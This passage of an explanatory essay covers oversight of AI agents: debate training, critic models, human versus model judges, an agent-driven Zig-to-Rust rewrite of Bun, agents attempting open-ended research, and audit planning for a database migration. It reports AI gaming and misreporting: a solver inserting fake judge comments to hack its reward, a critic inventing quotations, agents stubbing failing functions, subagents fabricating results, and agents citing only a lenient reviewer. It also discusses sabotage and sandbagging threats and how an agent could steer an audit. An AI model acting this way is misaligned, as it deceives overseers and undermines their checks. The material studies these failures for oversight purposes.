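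Lyu and colleagues tested their method, SERA, on two text-based games. In TextCraft-Synth, agents look up recipes and craft items. In TextWorld-Sync, they have to coordinate their work in a shared environment. The baseline was an earlier method that marks each subtask as solved or not.

| Training method | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
| --- | --- | --- |
| baseline | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| SERA without the decomposition reward | 74.8% | 60.3% |
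| SERA | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Most of the improvement came from better criteria, which help agents do the subtasks they have. The decomposition reward made no real difference in the crafting game. In the other game, it raised success on the hardest tasks from 5.4% to 22.9%, but success on medium tasks fell from 92.6% to 85.0%. These are averages of only three runs, some of which differed by several points.

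The games also make omissions easy to penalise. An agent that forgets an ingredient can't craft the item, and a program can detect that the item is missing. Training can therefore teach the agent which subtasks it needs without anyone listing them. A company could train migration agents this way only if it could tell afterwards which migrations had lost records.

### Training a critic

Debate experiments in 2026 mostly dealt with reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high marks from its judge without doing the task well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model read each solution and judged, without seeing the answer key, whether the final answer was right. The reward was based on these verdicts. In the debate version, the model being trained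 also played a critic that saw the solution, argued against it, and gained whatever the solver lost.

Without the critic, the judge's marks kept rising, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained some. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the answer key gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

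The critic learned to object to omissions, including skipped steps and unjustified claims, and the judge found these objections convincing. But the judge had to rule on the final answer, not on the reasoning. A solution can skip a step and still have the right answer, so the judge often had to work out the answer for itself after hearing the objection. The engineer's task is easier in this respect, since the engineer can reject a report with an important gap without finding out whether any records are missing.

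The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, it objected to trivial ambiguities and, by the end of training, rarely conceded that a solution was correct, although one version of its instructions told it to. With a judge that couldn't reason at length, it made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy with this weaker judge nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

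A word limit may hinder a challenger less when it has found an omission than when it has found a subtle error. "A billing job wrote invoices to the old database at two in the morning" is only fourteen words, and the engineer can look it up. The engineer does need to check, because a challenger could describe an invented job just as briefly.

A critic that knows the right answer may still fail to convince the judge. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic. It learned well when its task was to classify solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. Dividing a solution into steps doesn't necessarily make it easier to judge either. When Kenton and colleagues had the solver write numbered steps, without a critic, accuracy peaked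 below the baseline and then fell rapidly.

In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they would discard the critic after training and use only the solver's first answer. They therefore don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver improves. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible, regardless of the facts. This makes sense for training, but an engineer deciding about one report needs the critic when making that decision, and every false objection takes time to check.

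Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), accuracy in mathematics rose while the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The two results are compatible because a judge that rejects many correct solutions can still help train the solver if it rejects wrong ones more often, but its verdict on any particular solution may be nearly worthless. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The model could solve most of them at the start, which may be why Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning.

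### Whether the critic needs training

The research group Arcadia Alignment found a cheaper way to study debate, which doesn't involve training any model. It took 28 questions from three sources: programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored the results. Picking the highest-scoring of n randomly drawn solutions then imitates training, because it favours whatever the judge likes. If solutions are ranked from 1 to N, with N the best, the chance of picking the one with rank r is

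(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite comes up 2% of the time for n = 1 and about 18% of the time for n = 10.

Without a critic, favouring solutions that the judge scored highly made the programming solutions less accurate but raised the accuracy of the puzzle solutions by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic removed the harm in programming and helped with proofs. A rebuttal helped further with programming and puzzles but made the proofs worse. Solutions were about as accurate with a critic that simply followed its instructions as with one optimised by favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's score.

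Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after preliminary tests in which critics that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. One possible reason is that their solver trained for much longer. A solver that faces the same critic for thousands of rounds can learn what that critic overlooks, while picking the best of ten solutions to one question gives a solver little opportunity to do so. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that optimising the critic may start to help once the solver has learned to exploit an ordinary one. Its sample was too small to detect minor effects, so it regards the question as open.

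If a fixed critic becomes predictable, an obvious way to exploit it is to omit whatever it never asks about. For example, an agent whose critic always asks about row counts and never about scheduled jobs has reason to count rows carefully but not to check the scheduler.

The critics in Arcadia Alignment's experiments also had to write their objections without reasoning privately first. They often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. A challenger looking for an omission could easily have the same problem, since it may have to consider many possible gaps before it finds one that matters.

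In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that training language models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to counter obfuscated arguments, consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. They used reinforcement learning on tasks that involved reasoning about long texts and had checkable answers. Although the rewards closely followed the theory, the models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information.

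Guan and Hou conclude that training may not find the equilibrium that the theory describes, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. One failed attempt doesn't rule out success with other models or training methods.

### Human judges and model judges

Most of these experiments use a language model as the judge because people are too slow and expensive for training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can stand in for people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. By design, about half of the judges started with a correct belief about the general topic and half with a wrong one.

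Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. After the debate, the human judges were still only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and the comparison with model judges slightly favors them because they had much more room to improve.

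Earlier studies reviewed by Carro and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. These results support giving the challenger information that the engineer lacks, such as the scheduler's timetable.

Some judges answered a question about a related subtopic that the debate hadn't covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so the result is no evidence of an effect, although Carro and colleagues count it as a benefit that carries over. Similarly, in the migration, an engineer who has judged a convincing debate about row counts may have learned nothing about scheduled jobs.

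Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their answers. In panels of similar models, a minority that was right gave up its answer more often than a minority that was wrong changed its mind, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. Diverse panels showed the reverse pattern. An auditor who is the only one to notice an omission is a correct minority of one, and four others who missed it might talk the auditor out of it. Combining independent votes, weighted by the judges' confidence or another measure, removes the need for discussion. Weighted voting gave the best results for people, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but it didn't significantly help the models.

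If the auditors voted, the one who noticed the billing job would be outvoted by the other four. A claimed omission should be checked, however few people support it.

### Tasks with an answer key

Most of these experiments use mathematics, code and logic puzzles because researchers need to know the right answers to tell whether a method works. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they chose competition mathematics largely for this reason. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the judge's scores rose throughout training while the solutions got worse, and researchers could detect the decline only by checking the solutions against the answer key.

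An answer key also turns omissions into wrong answers. A program that doesn't handle an empty list fails a test with an empty list, a proof checker rejects a formal proof that skips a case, and a count of arrangements that overlooks one type comes out too low. But a slip in arithmetic lowers the score just as much, so a training method could raise accuracy by several points by preventing slips, without catching any more omissions.

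Open-ended tasks have no answer key. To score a research plan or a migration report for omissions, someone would need a list of everything it should have covered, and anyone who had that list could give it to the agent. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful model that isn't involved in the training. That could show whether debate brings a weak judge closer to a strong one. But if the strong model also misses scheduled jobs, it will give full marks to a report that omits them.

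Debates between two given answers can't measure whether a challenger would think of the billing job in the first place, which is another difficulty of open-ended work. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the researchers supplied both positions, so judges always had the true statement in front of them, with a capable model defending it.

Researchers could test this by deliberately removing subquestions from some decompositions and comparing how many omissions a judge finds alone and with a challenger. They would also need to include complete decompositions, because otherwise a challenger that always claims something is missing would get a perfect score, and critics in debate training tend to become like that. None of the experiments above ran this test. The closest is Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, which cut off part of a model's reasoning but measured whether the answer changed,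 not whether anyone noticed the gap.

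## Auditing work delegated to AI agents

When AI agents divide a task among themselves, the person who has to accept or reject the result can rarely read all of it. In May 2026, agents supervised by one engineer rewrote more than half a million lines of code in eleven days, and the engineer accepted the result. In another project, agents spent six days on each of two research questions, and experts rejected both papers. One reason for the difference is that the engineer could run the old program's tests on the new one, while the research questions had no comparable standard.

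### What a compiler and a test suite can cover

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the first project. Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. About 50 workflows did this, running up to 64 copies of a Claude model at once, and cost about $165,000 at list prices. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections.

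The main split was complete by construction, because Bun had 1,448 Zig files and the agents had to write a Rust version of each. A short program could confirm that none was missing. But a Rust file might not do everything that the Zig file did. The compiler catches some of these gaps, because it reports an error when one part of a program calls another that doesn't exist. At one point it reported about 16,000 errors of all kinds. When Sumner asked the agents to get everything to compile, though, they replaced some of the failing functions with stubs (empty stand-ins), which the compiler accepts. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the stubs stopped appearing within hours.

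The tests checked how the program behaves, which the compiler couldn't do. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they work whichever language Bun itself uses. On Linux, about 60,000 tests make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on every platform. He also made sure that the tests were really running and that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any, which would have been an easy way to hide failures.

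Even so, Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and broke after it. Most were wrong steps, caused by code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. At least one was an omission. The Zig code used a formula to size part of a list of file names, but the agents wrote 64 instead, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value. Nobody supplied it, and the maximum number of file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend leaving a visible placeholder where something is missing, but somebody has to search for the placeholders before accepting the work.

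In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of "unreviewed" new code. Sumner would dispute "unreviewed", because two AI reviewers checked every line and he read many himself. But Kelley is right about the tests, which show only that the new program behaves like the old one in the situations they cover. Any bug they missed before could still be in the new code.

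After the merge, Bun's developers added checks that depend less on anyone's list of situations. One is fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs. The fuzzer has run Bun's code for reading files and source code 100 billion times, leading to around 15 proposed fixes. Sumner also accepted the work in stages. When he merged it, he was confident enough to commit to Rust but not to release a new version. In June, Anthropic began shipping the Rust code inside its programming tool, Claude Code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy. The stable release of Bun 1.4 came later that summer.

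### Research without a standard to check against

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about the structure of language models' "personas" and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a tabular-data model's input has changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate computing budget. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

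Wrong steps were not the main problem. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines without help. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which was instructed to double-check such reports, caught all five.

One of the omissions has the same form as the gap in the database tree. The agent working on tables tried six statistics of its own design, found that none helped, and argued that no such method could exist. The six results may all be correct, but the conclusion also requires that no other statistic would work. One of the human reviewers called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had already objected that the failures of "six hand-designed statistics" don't establish the general claim, so the agent had a correct answer to the sufficiency question. The agents usually responded to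 such objections by adding caveats or narrowing their claims instead of trying something new.

Another omission arose after planning. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. When the first gave some positive results, the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. An auditor could find this omission by comparing the plan with the log, without knowing anything about personas.

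Most of the faults, however, were errors of judgement. The agents relied on small or hand-picked datasets, gave up their most ambitious ideas after weak tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An auditor can add a subquestion about whether the dataset is large enough, but only someone who knows the field can answer it. The AI reviewers raised many of the experts' main criticisms but listed them alongside numerous minor ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight.

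The agents set up their own AI reviewers, which accepted none of the drafts in about fifteen rounds. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers recognise weak research or reject everything. Two papers are also a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

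### Where delegation schemes assume that nothing is missing

One response to such failures is to delegate only what somebody can verify. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call this "contract-first decomposition" in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind. If a subtask's result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegating agent splits the subtask further, until an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof, can check each piece. *DelegateEval* (2026) concludes that whoever splits a task must also decide in advance how to show that it is complete.

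The Bun port fits this rule well because the tests existed before the work began. Research doesn't fit it, and Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify and needs either highly trusted agents or expensive oversight. Splitting the work further wouldn't have fixed the paper about tables, because an auditor can already verify each of the six experiments, and smaller pieces wouldn't help to decide whether six are enough.

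The rule stops splitting when every piece is verifiable, even if the pieces don't cover the whole task. The agent's five questions about the database satisfy the rule. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that the delegating agent should draw up several decompositions and estimate the success rate, cost and duration of each. Leaving out a necessary subtask makes a decomposition cheaper and faster, and the estimated success rate won't reflect a subtask that nobody thought of, so the incomplete proposal may look like the best one. An auditor can still search the rejected proposals for subtasks that the chosen one lacks.

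Long chains of delegation make omissions harder to see. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, A may be unable to monitor C directly. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B should check C's work and sign a report on it, while A checks whether B is a competent monitor. The signature proves that the report came from B. But if the task is to move a database and B never asked anyone to look at the scheduler, A receives a valid report for every subtask that was assigned and has no reason to expect another. It is safer to also agree on a test for the whole task, such as whether every record that was in the old database at nine in the morning is also in the new one.

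In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues consider a much larger claim, that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company won't cause unacceptable harm, for example by sabotaging the research. They split it into four:

- Debate training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well gives correct answers most of the time.
- The error rate stays low in use, because the training continues.
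- The agent works in a setting where the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The argument for the second claim compares debate with an ideal process called M, which constructs every possible breakdown of every claim, follows each one down to its final subclaims (leaves) and asks a judge about every leaf. Nobody could carry out M, but debate is supposed to give nearly the same answers. If the judge sees only leaves, M can accept an invalid argument, because every leaf can be true while a word changes meaning from one subclaim to another. This can happen even though M seems to rule out omissions by including every breakdown. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

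The argument that M's answers are true covers three possible problems and includes a side claim that there are no others. The evidence for the side claim is that people have tried hard enough to find others, so its strength depends on how well those people could imagine possible problems. Elsewhere, the main threat to training is described as an agent that avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. This claim is labeled "mostly a hunch", and the space for evidence is left empty, which is honest and shows readers exactly where the breakdown might be incomplete.

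The plan includes an extra check on research papers the agent writes. A specially trained copy of the model debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every one of several debates. Buhl and colleagues note that a paper with true but subtly misleading claims might get through.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of safety case for departing from practice in industries such as aviation, where engineers use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. Starting from hazards also makes omissions easier to find, as working backwards from a missing record did in the database example.

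### One person questioning one model

Often a person checking a model's claim has no second model to argue the other side and can only ask the first one for details. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when such questioning justifies accepting the claim. The claim stays fixed, and in each round the person chooses something to check. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. The person rejects it if any check fails or if the allotted rounds run out first.

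If every check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, a threshold for accepting claims can limit the risk of ever accepting a false one, whatever the model replies. For example, an organiser might want to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and violates at least one, checking a requirement at random has at least a 1/J chance of exposing the problem. With ten requirements, 29 random checks reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to below 5%.

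More checks also give a good schedule more chances to fail. If the model gives an inadequate answer or the organiser makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, a schedule without conflicts passes all 29 checks only about 75% of the time. Here the organiser would do better to check each of the ten requirements once. Random checks are more useful when a false claim fails many of them. For example, an auditor can check the product of two large matrices by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and comparing the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so the chance that it passes five times is at most 1 in 32.

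Zhang and colleagues assume a minimum chance of exposing a false claim, and whoever applies their method has to justify that minimum. For the schedule, the minimum comes from the list of requirements. If the list leaves out a speaker's late arrival, no random draw can select it. As in debate, the guarantee covers omissions only if the sufficiency question is on the list and the person asking can judge the answer.

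The method also assumes known limits on how often people make mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure these limits. Their simulations used a second language model in place of the person. They cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

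### An audit of the database tree

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 156 splits in the database tree are guaranteed to be complete by their form, such as those with one subquestion for each table on the database's own list. A program can confirm these in minutes. An auditor has to judge the other 56, which takes about 9.3 hours at ten minutes each. Suppose also that each of the 56 has a 5% chance of containing an omission, that the auditor catches 80% of omissions, and that the agent correctly repairs whatever the auditor finds.

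If each auditor has a 0.2 probability of missing a given omission, two independent auditors both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If their misses have a positive correlation r, that probability rises to 0.04 + 0.16r.

| Audit of the 56 splits | Hours | Chance that a given omission survives | Chance that at least one omission remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 100% | 94% |
| one auditor | 9.3 | 20% | 43% |
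| two independent auditors | 18.7 | 4% | 11% |
| two auditors with a correlation of 0.5 | 18.7 | 12% | 29% |

Even when a single careful auditor catches four out of five omissions, the tree of subquestions still has only about a 50% chance of being complete afterward, because any of its many splits could be missing something.

Before paying for a second auditor, the engineer should ask the agent to restructure the tree. For example, a branch that asks about every program and employee that might have written to the old database can become a single question about the database's log. If this leaves 16 splits that need judgement, one auditor needs 2.7 hours and two need 5.3 between them. With the same 5% rate, the chance that an omission remains is 15% after one auditor and 3% after two independent ones. But the splits that are hardest to restructure are probably also the most likely to be incomplete.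 If all the omissions were among these 16, the chances would stay at 43% and 11%, so restructuring would save over 13 hours of two auditors' time but would not reduce the risk.

A challenger is worth adding when it has information that the auditor lacks. Suppose it can read the scheduler's timetable and the billing records, and finds 70% of the omissions that one auditor missed among the original 56 splits. Each omission then has a 6% chance of going undetected, and the chance that any remains falls from 43% to about 15%. If the challenger raises 30 objections and each takes five minutes to check, the checking takes 2.5 hours, compared with 9.3 for another auditor. At 112 objections, the two would take equally long. The engineer can therefore limit the number of objections and require each to describe a situation in which records are missing, which would also make serious gaps easier to spot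 among trivial ones.

Whether to accept the migration depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that refusing it and repeating it with the old database frozen costs $20,000, while accepting a migration that lost records costs $500,000. The engineer should then refuse if the chance of a loss is above 4%. If one in four omissions hides a real loss, that chance is about 13% after one auditor, 8% after two correlated auditors and 3% after two independent ones, so the engineer should accept only in the last case.

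The engineer can also reduce the cost of a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues cite deleting a database as an irreversible action that needs especially strict control. If the company switches to the new database but keeps the old one for a month, it can restore missing invoices when customers or accountants notice they are gone. If that reduces the cost of a loss to $100,000, the engineer can accept a risk of up to 20%, and one auditor is enough.

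Sometimes the engineer should refuse without doing any of this arithmetic. If the auditor finds ten omissions in the 56 splits, two or three more probably remain, and the assumed 5% rate was far too low. Getting a new tree from an agent with better information is then likely to be a better use of time than repairing the old one. The engineer should also refuse if the conclusion depends on a split that nobody can judge and the agent can't restructure, such as one where the failure of six statistics is taken to show that no statistic would work.

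### How an agent can steer the audit

An agent that chooses its own subquestions also determines what the auditor checks, and it can mislead the auditor without intending to. If it writes 112 splits that need judgement instead of 56, an auditor with 9.3 hours has five minutes for each instead of ten. If the detection rate then falls from 80% to 60%, each omission is twice as likely to go undetected. A company can prevent this by limiting the size of the tree and sending back any tree over the limit. It should also use its own program to decide which splits are complete by form, because an agent could otherwise avoid scrutiny of a doubtful split by labelling it complete by form.

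The agent shouldn't choose its reviewers. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave the favourable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An engineer who reads only the agent's account of its reviews could get the same false impression, so the engineer needs to see every review. The engineer should also keep the agent's first plan and ask for a reason whenever the final tree omits one of its questions.

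In a conversation, the agent's answers influence what the person asks next. A detailed reply about row counts invites another question about row counts. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a single model or person argued for an answer, often a wrong one, to human judges. Many of the judges' errors arose because the model or person had obscured the relevant evidence. Zhang and colleagues allow questions to follow the conversation as long as each round has a probability, fixed beforehand, of using a reference check that the answers can't influence. If that probability is one half, the organiser of the conference can spend about half the rounds on follow-up questions. The guaranteed chance of exposing a conflict in each round then falls from 10% to 5%, so reducing the risk of missing a conflict below 5% takes 59 rounds instead of 29.

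For the migration, the engineer has to base the reference checks on something the agent didn't write, because every question in the agent's tree is about the snapshot. The engineer could sample records from the old database as it stands the next morning, with extra samples from those written overnight, or use the causes of data loss in the company's past migrations.
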